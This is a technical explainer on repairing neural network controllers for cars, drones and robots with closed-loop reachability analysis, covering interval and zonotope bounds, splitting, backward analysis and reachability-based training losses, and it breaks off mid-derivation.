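# Repairing neural network controllers with closed-loop reachability analysis

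## What it means to repair a controller in a closed loop

A neural network controller is a trained function that takes in measurements from a machine, such as its speed and position, and returns a command, such as an acceleration. Engineers train these controllers for cars, aircraft, spacecraft and robots, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts the network towards those that receive a higher numerical reward. A high reward does not guarantee that the machine stays out of danger. Verification tools can sometimes prove that no run of the machine ends in a dangerous state. Controller repair begins when a tool cannot certify a controller that mostly works. The engineer then wants to change the controller just enough for the tool to certify it.

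### A car that follows another car

The usual introductory example is adaptive cruise control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the write-up of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, gives a version with all the numerical values. Two cars drive in one lane, and the lead car suddenly brakes. The car behind, called the ego car, has a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. The network takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed as inputs, and outputs a commanded acceleration.

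The two cars are the *plant*, the physical system under control. Equations describe how its state changes, and for each car they are

$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{a} = -2a + 2a_c - \mu v^2,$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ speed, $a$ the actual acceleration, $a_c$ the commanded one and $\mu = 0.0001$ a coefficient for air drag. The third equation makes the actual acceleration lag behind the command by about half a second, so a command to brake does not slow the car at once.

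The network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, an interval called the *control step*. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because each command changes the state on which the next command depends. Sasaki and colleagues require safety for five seconds, a *horizon* of 50 control steps, so the fiftieth command depends on the effects of the 49 before it.

Safety here means keeping a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the ego car travels in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres in total at 30 m/s. The *unsafe set* contains every state with a smaller gap, including many without a collision, and the *safe set* contains all other states. The *starting set* covers ego speeds from 30 to 30.2 m/s, lead speeds from 32 to 32.2 m/s and gaps from 79 to 100 metres. A verifier must determine whether any state in the starting set leads into the unsafe set within 50 steps. CORA, one of the four competing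 tools, proved in about three seconds that none does.

### Why simulation cannot settle the question

A simulation checks the controller from only one starting state at a time, and the starting set contains infinitely many. Random sampling reduces the uncertainty but does not eliminate it. If 0.1 percent of the starting states led to a violation, 1,000 random runs would still have about a 37 percent chance of finding none. Rare failures are also the most likely to survive training, because training also visits only finitely many states.

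A single bad run is strong evidence of a violation, but the CORA team still recomputes the run with sets before declaring one, because an ordinary simulation only approximates the solution to the plant's equations.

Verification tools therefore push whole sets of states through the loop. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, define the sets by a recursion. Write $F_\pi$ for one control step of the closed loop under the controller $\pi$, and $\mathcal{X}_0$ for the starting set. Then

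$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \mathcal{X}_0, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{k+1} = F_\pi(\mathcal{R}_k).$$

The *reachable set* is the union of all these sets up to the horizon, together with the states the plant passes through between control steps. Everett and colleagues work in discrete time and check only the states at each step. For a car, the states between steps also matter, because the gap can shrink and recover within a single step. If the reachable set does not overlap the unsafe set, every starting state is safe.

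The reachable set can rarely be computed exactly. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, the problem is undecidable. Tools instead compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and usually some states that the plant never enters.

A small calculation shows where the surplus comes from. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a simpler car-following plant with two state variables, the gap $p$ and the relative speed $v$, which is negative while the cars approach each other. Under a constant relative acceleration $a$, one step of 0.1 seconds gives

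$$p' = p + 0.1\,v + 0.005\,a, \qquad v' = v + 0.1\,a.$$

Suppose the controller outputs $a = 20$ m/s² for every state with $p$ between 10 and 11 metres and $v$ between −5 and −4 m/s. The smallest box containing the states one step later has $p'$ from 9.6 to 10.7 metres and $v'$ from −3 to −2 m/s. This box includes the state $(9.6, -2)$, which no trajectory reaches, because a car that ends at −2 m/s began at −4 m/s, and from there the gap cannot fall below 9.7 metres. The true set is a parallelogram of area 1, while the box has area 1.1. The next step starts from the box, so the excess accumulates unless the tool counteracts it.

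### What a failed proof means

The over-approximation contains every reachable state, so if it avoids the unsafe set, the closed loop is safe, at least as the plant equations describe it. Whether those equations match the real plant is a separate question. If the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, the loop may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the loop never reaches, such as $(9.6, -2)$. Such an overlap is a *false alarm*. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool as *sound*, because every region of starting states that it passes is safe, and *incomplete*, because it also fails some safe regions. The tool should therefore report each region as either "safe" or "unknown".

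Two cases from 2026 show how wide the gap can be. In the competition's spacecraft-docking problem, CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds because the computed set grew disproportionately large, although the simulated runs looked stable. Kresse and colleagues studied a controller that steers a simulated car past two obstacles. It did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, yet the over-approximated reachable set touched the unsafe set at the third control step. They repaired the controller and proved it safe, but the sampled runs had rarely entered some of the regions they changed. Those regions may contain rare failures that the sampling missed, or they may be artefacts of the boxes. They leave that question open.

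### The repair problem

A repair problem has five given parts: a controller $\pi_0$, the plant equations, a starting set $\mathcal{X}_0$, an unsafe set $\mathcal{U}$ and a horizon $H$. Write $\overline{\mathcal{R}}_{\pi,H}(\mathcal{X}_0)$ for the over-approximated reachable set under $\pi$. The task is to find

$$\min_{\pi'} \; d(\pi', \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \overline{\mathcal{R}}_{\pi',H}(\mathcal{X}_0) \cap \mathcal{U} = \emptyset,$$

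where $d$ measures how far the new controller departs from the old one. A computation that establishes the constraint is a *certificate*: it proves that no trajectory from the starting set enters the unsafe set within the horizon.

The constraint applies to the over-approximation, not the true reachable set, so whether a controller needs repair depends on the analysis method. A safe controller may still need changing because the boxes are too coarse, though it might have been verified unchanged with a tighter method. An engineer who needs the certificate may accept this, but the number of changes in a repair is then a poor measure of how many faults the controller had.

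Researchers define $d$ differently. The earlier formulations that Lu and colleagues summarise minimise a general cost for every starting state, for example the difference between the trajectories that the old and new controllers produce from it. Kresse and colleagues compare commands instead. Their controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells with one command each, and the repair tries to keep the summed change in those commands small. The two measures can disagree badly. A single altered command can send the car along a different path for the rest of the run, but changes in states the car never visits don't affect any trajectory, even if there are a thousand of them. A repair that changes the controller "as little as possible" is usually not a proven minimum. The corresponding problem is NP-complete even for simple games on finite graphs, and Kresse and colleagues give the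 optimiser 60 seconds and take the best answer found in that time.

The problem may also have no solution. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, from whom Kresse and colleagues take their car-following plant, prove safety for starting states with

$$p > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad 2Bp \ge v^2,$$

where $B$ is the strongest available braking. The second condition says that the gap is at least the stopping distance. With $B = 100$ m/s², the value in both papers (far beyond any real car), two cars that close at 20 m/s need 2 metres. At 1.5 metres they have not touched, so the state lies in the safe set, but it also lies in the *losing set*, from which no sequence of commands avoids the collision. No repair can certify a starting set that contains such a state.

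Even without doomed states, repairing a controller for one starting state can break it for another, because all starting states share the same network weights. Lu and colleagues give the example of a care robot that is slow to reach a patient when it starts from the kitchen. Retraining it on the kitchen may spoil its path from the living room. They therefore drop the requirement that every start succeed, and instead try to repair as many starting states as possible while preserving every start that already worked. The original controller meets that condition, so the relaxed problem always has a solution, though it may leave some of the starting set uncertified.

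### The network's outputs and the plant's states

Much of the work called reachability-based repair never computes a reachable set in the sense used here. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest example. It defines a safety property as a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, without including the plant. A network is safe if no input in the first set produces an output in the second. The method computes the *output set*, which is all the outputs that the network alone can give for those inputs, and retrains the network until the output set contains nothing forbidden and performance stays above a threshold. The paper applies this method to an aircraft collision-avoidance network and a rocket lander.

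For the cruise controller, a property of this kind might require a braking command whenever the gap is under 60 metres and the ego car is faster than the car ahead. A tool can prove that the network satisfies this property, but that doesn't prove that the gap stays above the required distance. The gap depends on how quickly the car slows down, and the output set contains no information about that.

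An experiment by Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, an earlier verification tool, illustrates the difference. They trained a cruise-control network on a linear plant without drag and analysed it for a lead car that brakes harder than in the 2026 version, with starting speeds from 24 to 30 m/s in bands of 1 m/s. On the linear plant, the three faster bands were safe and the three slower ones unsafe. They then analysed the same network on a continuous-time plant with drag. The drag term reduces acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s² at 30 m/s, yet all six bands came out unsafe, which they call surprising. The network's output set for any given set of inputs was the same on both plants, and only the reachable set had changed. A closed-loop certificate therefore holds for the plant equations, and for a real car only as far as those equations describe it.

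An output check can still carry a closed-loop guarantee if somebody has first done the work on the plant. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer derive a rule for which accelerations are allowed in which state: after one more control step of length $T$ the gap must still exceed the stopping distance,

$$2B\left(p + Tv + \tfrac{1}{2}T^2 a\right) > (v + Ta)^2,$$

with a further condition that excludes contact during the step. They prove once, on the plant, that any controller which obeys the rule is safe for unlimited time. After that it is enough to check the network against the rule. The difficulty has moved into finding the rule, which is easy for two cars on a straight road and unsolved for many other plants.

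Where no such rule exists, the analysis has to follow the loop, and output sets alone are not enough for that. Everett and colleagues point out that bounding the possible commands and applying the extreme ones in every state gives sets that are far too large, because the network does not command its hardest braking and its hardest acceleration in the same state. The analysis has to keep track of which command goes with which state. The verification community has separate competitions for networks alone, in the yearly VNN-COMP, and for closed loops, in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report.

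### Neighbouring approaches, and the repair cycle

A *shield* is a monitor that runs alongside the controller and overrides unsafe commands. It does not fix the network's faults, and its overrides can reduce performance. In *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (2022), a runtime filter kept a following car safe but worsened its long-run driving, which ideally would have settled at the lead car's speed of 16 m/s. Repair happens before deployment and needs no monitor afterwards, although a repair that overwrites commands in a few small regions is close to a shield built into the controller.

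A controller trained from scratch has no earlier behaviour to preserve. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), for instance, computes sets of states from which bounded commands can steer the plant safely to its target, then uses those sets to guide the training of a new network.

Most repair methods repeat a cycle of operations. The tool first analyses the loop step by step from the starting set, until the over-approximation of the reachable states touches the unsafe set or the horizon ends. If the sets touch, the tool identifies the starting states, step and commands involved, and checks whether the overlap remains after *splitting*, which divides a set into smaller pieces to allow tighter bounds. The repair then changes the controller, either by retraining its weights with a penalty or a constraint, or by replacing its commands in particular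 regions. For a car that needs half a second to respond, the command to change may come well before the step at which the overlap appeared.

The tool then has to check the loop again, because a changed command sends the plant into states that the previous analysis may not have covered. The old reachable sets are valid only up to the earliest step that the change affects. The new analysis may find another overlap, and the controller then needs another repair. Plain retraining on the failures found so far does not guarantee that this cycle ends.

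## Computing reachable sets and locating the unsafe behaviour

### One step of propagation

A verifier computes the closed loop's reachable sets one control step at a time, beginning with the starting set. At each step, it bounds the commands the network can output over the current set of states, propagates the states and commands through the plant equations, and encloses the result in a set simple enough to store. The next step starts from that enclosure.

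A plant with one state variable and a controller with one weight are small enough to follow by hand. Let

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad u = -\theta x, \qquad \theta = 0.1.$$

Without a command, the state grows by 20 percent per step. The command subtracts a tenth of the state, so the closed loop is $x' = 1.1x$. The starting set is $[0.5, 1]$, and a state is safe if $|x| \le 1.25$.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, represents every quantity by its smallest and largest values. For $x$ between 0.5 and 1, the command lies between −0.1 and −0.05, so the next state is at most $1.2 \cdot 1 - 0.05 = 1.15$ and at least $1.2 \cdot 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.5$. Repeating the computation from $[0.5, 1.15]$ gives the later rows.

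| Step | Exact reachable set | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.55, 1.1] | [0.5, 1.15] |
| 2 | [0.605, 1.21] | [0.485, 1.33] |
| 3 | [0.6655, 1.331] | [0.449, 1.5475] |

The interval bound first exceeds 1.25 at step 2, but the loop can reach at most 1.21 at that step, so this overlap is a false alarm. The overlap at step 3 is a real violation, because the start $x = 1$ leads to 1.331. A tool that has only the right-hand column cannot distinguish the two cases.

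### Where the surplus comes from

The bound of 1.15 pairs the state $x = 1$ with the command −0.05, which the controller gives only at $x = 0.5$. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the command as independent of the state. The true interval widens by a factor of $1.2 - \theta = 1.1$ per step, but the computed one widens by $1.2 + \theta = 1.3$, because the uncertainty in the command is added to the uncertainty in the state instead of cancelling part of it.

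Raising $\theta$ to 0.3 makes the state shrink by 10 percent per step, so no trajectory ever exceeds 1. However, the computed intervals now widen by 50 percent at every step, and their upper end reaches 1.39 at step 3. The analysis would therefore reject this repair, even though the controller is safe for all time.

The other source of looseness is enclosing the set again at every step, which researchers call the wrapping effect. It does not occur in this example, because a continuous map turns an interval into an interval. It does occur with two state variables, as with the parallelogram in the car-following plant, whose enclosing box was 10 percent larger. The excess can grow quickly. If a plant rotates a unit square by 45 degrees per step, the true area stays the same, but drawing a new upright box around the computed set after each step doubles the computed area. After eight steps, the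 square is back where it started, and the box has 256 times its area.

### Boxes, zonotopes, Taylor models and linear bounds

Tools reduce both kinds of looseness by storing more than a box. A *zonotope* consists of a centre and a list of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a factor that ranges from −1 to 1. The starting set of the example is $x = 0.75 + 0.25\beta$. The command is $u = -0.075 - 0.025\beta$ with the same $\beta$, so the plant gives $x' = 0.825 + 0.275\beta$, whose maximum is the exact value of 1.1. Shared factors also avoid wrapping on linear plants. The parallelogram of the car-following plant becomes

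$$p' = 10.15 + 0.5\beta_1 + 0.05\beta_2, \qquad v' = -2.5 + 0.5\beta_2,$$

which excludes the unreachable state $(9.6, -2)$.

Neural networks are not linear, though. In many controllers each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. If $z$ can take both signs over the current set, the zonotope needs an error term with a new factor. Generators accumulate from step to step until the tool merges the small ones into a box, which reintroduces some wrapping. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of factors, so they can describe curved sets.

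A *Taylor model* represents the state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that contains the error. It is accurate on narrow sets but can fail on wide ones, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. A Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest point in the complex plane where the function blows up. For a sigmoid $\sigma(x/\tau)$, a smooth switch that gets sharper as $\tau$ shrinks, that distance is $\pi\tau$ when the expansion is centred on the switching point. With $\tau = 0.25$ it is about 0.79, and raising the degree of the polynomial does not help on a set that extends further. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials to fit the whole interval. On a loop with such a switch, the Taylor enclosure diverged after about 21 steps, while the Chebyshev enclosure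 lasted all 100. However, they had picked a starting set that was too wide for the Taylor version but not for the Chebyshev version. For this family of loops, the widest starting set that the Chebyshev version could certify was only 9 to 16 percent wider than the Taylor version's.

*Linear bounds* enclose each command between two linear functions of the state. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, produces

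$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x + \overline{b}$$

for all $x$ in a given box. If a ReLU input ranges over $[l, h]$ with $l < 0 < h$, the neuron's output lies below the line through $(l, 0)$ and $(h, h)$ and above a line such as zero. CROWN substitutes these lines from the output layer back to the input, so that errors in one layer can partly cancel in the next. In the example both bounds equal $-0.1x$, and substituting them into the plant gives $x' = 1.1x$ and the exact maximum. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a tool built around CROWN, applies the bounds to network and plant together as a single function. If the tool then stores only a box after each step, wrapping remains.

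| Stored set | Tightness | Cost | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Loosest, with no link between variables | Two numbers per variable | Easy to compute, but bounds can overflow |
| Zonotope | Exact on linear plants, looser on curved sets | Grows with the generators until the tool merges them | Available, with jumps where the merging changes |
| Taylor model | Tight on narrow sets, can diverge on wide ones | The number of terms rises steeply with dimension and degree | Practical on a GPU once the polynomial has a fixed size |
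| CROWN bounds | Tight where the network is nearly linear | Moderate, even for deep networks | Available for every network weight |

The gradient column matters because retraining depends on knowing how a small change in each weight moves the edge of the reachable set. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute CROWN boxes step by step and differentiate them with respect to the controller's weights. In one of their experiments, a linear controller steered a simulated vehicle to its goal and every sampled trajectory missed the obstacles, but the computed boxes intersected one, so the collision warning was probably false.

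A tool can compute exact reachable sets for a ReLU network if it tracks the sign of each neuron input that could be either positive or negative. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this with hybrid zonotopes, which contain on/off variables as well as continuous ones. The set's description grows with the number of such neurons, which increases with the size of the starting set and the number of steps. Once the description reaches a chosen size, the method drops the on/off variable for some neurons and encloses the graph of each in a triangle. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $h$, the triangle is bounded below by zero and $z$, and above by the line through $(l, 0)$ and $(h, h)$.

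Many tools represent the plant and the network differently, and converting between the two representations can lose information. Some earlier tools reduced a Taylor model to plain intervals before passing it to CROWN, which discarded the dependencies between state variables. DiffReach, the tool presented in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026), avoids this by forcing CROWN's upper and lower bounding functions to have the same slope. The network's output is then again a linear function plus an error interval, which the plant computation can use unchanged. DiffReach also restricts the polynomials to linear terms and one simple kind of quadratic term, so that the arrays keep a fixed size and a GPU can process many sets at once.

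Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with the interval tool immrax on the equations of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. immrax was slightly faster, but its bounds overflowed to infinity in up to 95 percent of cases and remained loose even when the starting set was split into 64 pieces. They also compared DiffReach with a CROWN implementation that bounds all time steps jointly, using a randomly initialised network. DiffReach was about 100 times faster, but its bounds were slightly looser.

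### The states between control steps

The controller holds each command constant until the next step while the plant keeps moving. Take the car-following plant with a gap of 0.1 metres, a closing speed of 5 m/s and the plant's full relative acceleration of 100 m/s². After one control step of 0.1 seconds, the gap is

$$0.1 - 5 \cdot 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 100 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.1 \text{ metres}$$

again, and the cars are moving apart. Halfway through the step, the same formula gives −0.025 metres, so the cars have collided. A check at the control steps alone would pass this run.

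To cover the whole interval, Shen and Chou divide each control step into smaller ones and compute a Taylor model in both the starting state and time. They treat the command as an extra state variable with zero derivative, which preserves its dependence on the state at the start of the control step. The tool proves the error interval separately. It picks a trial interval, substitutes the polynomial plus that interval into the integrated plant equation, and checks whether the resulting error lies inside the trial interval. If so, the enclosure is valid throughout the small step. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the trial interval and repeats the check.

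Much published work leaves out the analysis needed to cover the continuous plant. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates hold for a plant that a numerical formula advances from one step to the next. Extending them to the continuous plant requires a bound on the formula's error and an enclosure of the states reached within each step. They argue that omitting both does not bias their comparison of the Taylor and Chebyshev versions, since each would need the same additions. A repair that relies on such a certificate would still need them to cover the continuous plant.

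### Splitting and multi-step bounds

When the reachable set touches the unsafe set, the cheapest way to test the overlap is usually to split the starting set and analyse the pieces separately. In the example with $\theta = 0.1$ and $n$ equal pieces, the highest interval bound at step 2 is

$$1.21 + \frac{0.12}{n}.$$

The bound is 1.33 with one piece and 1.24 with four, which is below 1.25 and removes the false alarm. At step 3 the bound with $n$ pieces is $1.331 + 0.2165/n$, which stays above 1.25 for every $n$. The tool can determine whether that alarm is real by running the system from $x = 1$.

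Splitting also tightens the bounds on the network. For a ReLU input between −1 and 1, the linear upper bound is 0.5 above the true output at zero. If the interval is split at zero, the neuron is linear on each half, so the bounds are exact.

Everett and colleagues measured the gain from splitting the starting set on a plant with two state variables, position and speed. They define the error as how much the area of the computed set exceeds that of the smallest box around sampled states. Without splitting, their CROWN-based method took 0.63 seconds and had an error of 848, too large to verify a five-step safety property. With the starting set split into 16 pieces, it took 9.87 seconds, the error fell to about 20, and the method verified the property. An older method that solves a harder optimisation problem took 20 seconds without splitting and had an error of 206, so it was slower and less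 accurate than the CROWN-based method with splitting.

The advantage shrinks as the number of state variables grows. Cutting each variable's range into four gives 16 pieces for two variables, 4,096 for six and almost 17 million for twelve. Shen and Chou offset some of the added run time by analysing pieces in parallel. In one test, using eight pieces reduced the volume of the reachable set from 92 to 28 and raised the run time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, even 512 pieces reduced the width of the hand's computed range by only 13 percent in one direction and 27 percent in the other. The widths were about 1.5 times those found from 100,000 sampled runs, which may have missed some reachable states.

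A *symbolic multi-step bound* treats several steps as one function, which avoids re-enclosure between them. In the example, two steps together give $x_2 = 1.21\,x_0$, whose maximum is 1.21 without any splitting. For a network, the tool must analyse one copy of the controller and plant for every step in the block, so a bound over the whole horizon soon requires too much computation. One compromise alternates faster single-step bounds with multi-step bounds on a fixed schedule, but this may place the multi-step bounds where the reachable set is far from the unsafe region.

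*Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) describes CARV, a method that refines reachable sets only where the safety constraint requires it and limits the length of each multi-step bound. On a ground robot with three state variables, CARV completed the proof in 9.3 seconds, while splitting took 540 seconds and a fixed schedule of multi-step bounds failed. On a quadrotor model with six variables, it was the only one of four methods to succeed, taking 32 seconds. Selective refinement also suits repair, which needs tight bounds mainly where a reachable set touches the unsafe region.

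### Tracing an overlap to the states responsible

A repair also needs to know which starting states and commands produced the overlap. If the tool keeps a label on each piece of the starting set, the pieces themselves supply the answer. At step 3 of the example, the four pieces have these upper bounds:

| Starting piece | Bound at step 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.625] | 0.886 | safe |
| [0.625, 0.75] | 1.052 | safe |
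| [0.75, 0.875] | 1.219 | safe |
| [0.875, 1] | 1.385 | unknown |

Only the piece from 0.875 to 1 needs attention. Its intervals show that the contributing commands ranged from −0.1 to −0.0875 at the first step and from about −0.111 to −0.095 at the second. The piece still contains both safe and unsafe starting states, because the true violations come only from starts above $1.25/1.331 \approx 0.939$.

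Further splitting locates the border more precisely, but slowly. With eight pieces, the one from 0.875 to 0.9375 has an upper bound of 1.275, although no state starting in it goes beyond 1.248. This region has false alarms until the pieces are about a hundred times narrower than the starting set. Farther from the border, splitting can also prove that a piece is unsafe. With 16 pieces, the highest has a *lower* bound of 1.276, which proves that every start in it fails. Some tools merge overlapping boxes to limit their number. They must then record which boxes went into each merged one, as the repair algorithm ReachECO does.

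The alternative is to compute backward from the unsafe set. In the example, a state above 1.25 at step 3 must have been above 1.136 at step 2, above 1.033 at step 1 and above 0.939 at the start. This gives the states that lead to the violation at every step. They do so only under the present controller, unlike the states of the losing set, which no controller can keep safe. A state of 1.1 at step 1 leads to a violation with $\theta = 0.1$ but not with a stronger command, so repair can still help there.

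Going backward through a network is harder than going forward, because a network generally has no inverse and many inputs can produce the same output. The usual method starts from a domain large enough to contain all relevant states and finds those that could have a successor in the unsafe set. Bounds on the network are loose over a large domain, so the result is loose too, but it can serve as a smaller domain for another round. In the example, suppose $x$ is known only to lie in $[-2, 2]$. The command can then be as high as 0.2, and any state above $(1.25 - 0.2)/1.2 = 0.875$ might lead to a violation one step later. On $[0.875, 2]$ the command is at most −0.0875, which raises the threshold to 1.115. The next round gives 1.135, close to the exact threshold of 1.136.

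### FaBRIC: forward and backward analysis together

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extended this refinement to nonlinear plants and combined it with forward analysis. The strategy, FaBRIC, divides a horizon of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the starting set and $B$ backward steps from the unsafe set. The loop is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set misses every backward set. Neither computation has to cover the whole horizon, so each accumulates surplus over fewer steps.

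The backward computation encloses the nonlinear parts of the plant between piecewise linear bounds and writes the ReLU network as linear constraints with binary variables. An optimiser then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which the next state can be unsafe. These values form a box, which becomes the domain for the next round, until the volume hardly changes or ten rounds are complete. One set of constraints can also describe several steps jointly, as in a symbolic forward bound.

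If disturbances act on the plant, a state can have several possible successors, so Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that *may* reach a target from states that *must*. To prove safety, the tool has to over-approximate the states that may reach the unsafe set, and to prove that the plant reaches a goal, it has to under-approximate the states that must reach the goal. One of their under-approximation methods samples states, keeps those that a forward analysis confirms, fits a box among them and certifies the whole box. They apply this method only to goals. If it were applied to the unsafe set, it would return only states that are certain to fail, so a repair based on them would not target false alarms.

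The refinement had a large effect in tests of five backward steps. On a model of an aircraft's attitude with six state variables and the medium-sized controller, the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP took 1,903 seconds to return a set of volume 373,000. This set covered about 63 percent of the operating domain, too much to locate the unsafe behaviour. The new method returned a set of volume 25,700 after 91 seconds without refinement, and 125 after 1,060 seconds with it. HyBReach-MILP often hit the limit of 900 seconds per optimisation, so part of the difference is due to that limit. On the easiest benchmark, HyBReach-MILP was faster than the new method, and its sets were slightly tighter than those the new method produced without refinement.

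Akinwande and colleagues tested the full strategy on three plants from the yearly tool competition, training controllers of three sizes for each. The plants include TORA, a cart with a rotating actuator, and the unicycle, a simplified car. The baseline was a forward-only method that three of the four researchers had published with another colleague. The ranges below cover the three controller sizes.

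| Plant | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FaBRIC, avoiding the unsafe set | FaBRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 4 variables | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 10–17 s |
| Unicycle, 4 variables | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
| Attitude, 6 variables | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

For a repair that only has to keep the plant out of the unsafe set, the forward-only and avoidance columns are the ones to compare. FaBRIC was 4.5 to 7 times faster than the forward-only baseline on the unicycle and about 1.7 times faster on the attitude model, but about three times slower on TORA, where the backward analysis takes more time than it saves. One forward-only run also shows whether the plant reaches its goal, whereas FaBRIC needs a separate run for that. Counting both runs, FaBRIC was still 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on the unicycle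 but took about twice as long as the baseline on the attitude model.

These times are for a single verification, and a repair cycle needs a new one after every change to the controller. The unicycle's starting set is only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate, yet a proof took more than four minutes. The plants advance in discrete steps, so the proofs do not cover the states between steps. Akinwande and colleagues chose the division between forward and backward steps by hand and leave automating that choice to future work.

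## Turning an unsafe reachable set into a training loss

Retraining usually relies on *gradient descent*. A program computes the *loss*, a number that is large when the network does badly, and its *gradient*, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An overlap between a reachable set and the unsafe set is a shape, so retraining first needs a formula that turns the shape into a number. Ideally, this number is zero exactly when the tool can certify the controller, and gradient descent brings it to zero from any other controller.

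### A loss for the one-weight controller

The example from the previous section has a single weight, so its gradient is a single slope. The closed loop is $x' = 1.2x - \theta x$ with $\theta = 0.1$, the starting set is $[0.5, 1]$, and a state is safe if $|x| \le 1.25$. A natural loss is the amount by which the computed interval at step 3 exceeds the limit,

$$L(\theta) = \max(0,\; h_3 - 1.25),$$

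where $h_3$ is the upper end of that interval. A complete loss would have a similar term for every step.

Interval propagation turns an interval $[l, h]$ into one with the ends

$$l' = 1.2\,l - \theta h, \qquad h' = 1.2\,h - \theta l.$$

Differentiating both equations with respect to $\theta$ gives the slopes of the new ends from the slopes of the old ones:

$$\frac{dl'}{d\theta} = 1.2\,\frac{dl}{d\theta} - h - \theta\,\frac{dh}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{dh'}{d\theta} = 1.2\,\frac{dh}{d\theta} - l - \theta\,\frac{dl}{d\theta}.$$

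The starting set does not depend on $\theta$, so both slopes begin at zero.

| Step | Lower end | Upper end | Slope of lower end | Slope of upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 1.33 | −2.3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 1.5475 | −3.99 | −1.455 |

The last slope means that raising $\theta$ by 0.01 lowers the bound by about 0.015, so gradient descent strengthens the command, as intended. Training software automatically computes the corresponding slope for every weight of a large network, provided each operation in the reachability computation has a derivative.

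### How a loose bound stalls training

Suppose the first update raises $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.17. The true loop became safe at $\theta \approx 0.123$ and is still safe at 0.17, where the worst start, $x = 1$, reaches only 1.093 at step 3. But the computed bound has fallen only from 1.548 to 1.462, so the loss is still positive and training continues.

Written out in full, the bound is

$$h_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1.5\,(1.2-\theta)^3 + 0.5\,(1.2+\theta)^3\right].$$

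The first term comes from the midpoint of the interval and shrinks as $\theta$ rises, while the second comes from its width and grows. The bound reaches its minimum of 1.389 at $\theta \approx 0.32$, where these two effects balance. The slope there is zero, so training stops without a certificate because the bound is still above 1.25. By then the state, which used to grow by 10 percent per step, shrinks by 12 percent, although growth of up to 7.7 percent would have been safe.

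More training cannot help, but splitting the starting set can. With two halves, the bound for the upper half is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1.75\,(1.2-\theta)^3 + 0.25\,(1.2+\theta)^3\right],$$

which equals 1.218 at $\theta = 0.2$. The lower half and the earlier steps have smaller bounds, so this controller obtains a certificate for three steps. Finer splitting lets training stop sooner:

| Pieces of the starting set | Smallest $\theta$ with a certificate | Change from 0.1 |
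|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.134 | 0.034 |
| Exact analysis | 0.123 | 0.023 |

With two pieces, the weight has to move almost four times as far as safety requires. A loose bound can therefore stall a repair or force changes that are needed only because the bound is loose.

### Exact unsafe regions as training targets

Exact analysis avoids both problems, and Yang and colleagues base their repair method on it. They apply it to the output set of the network alone, without a plant. In 2021, they added the unsafe inputs they found to the training data. Their 2022 revision uses a distance-based loss.

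The analysis follows the input set through the network and cuts it in two wherever a ReLU's input changes sign. The network is linear on each resulting piece, so the outputs of each piece form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The analysis then intersects each polytope with the unsafe set and traces the overlap back to the inputs that produce it. Because the network is linear on each piece, every corner $y_j$ of the unsafe outputs comes from a known corner $x_j$ of the unsafe inputs.

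For each corner, the tool finds the nearest safe output $\hat{y}_j$ by moving at a right angle to the closest face of the unsafe set and going slightly past it. The loss adds up these distances over all corners and all safety properties:

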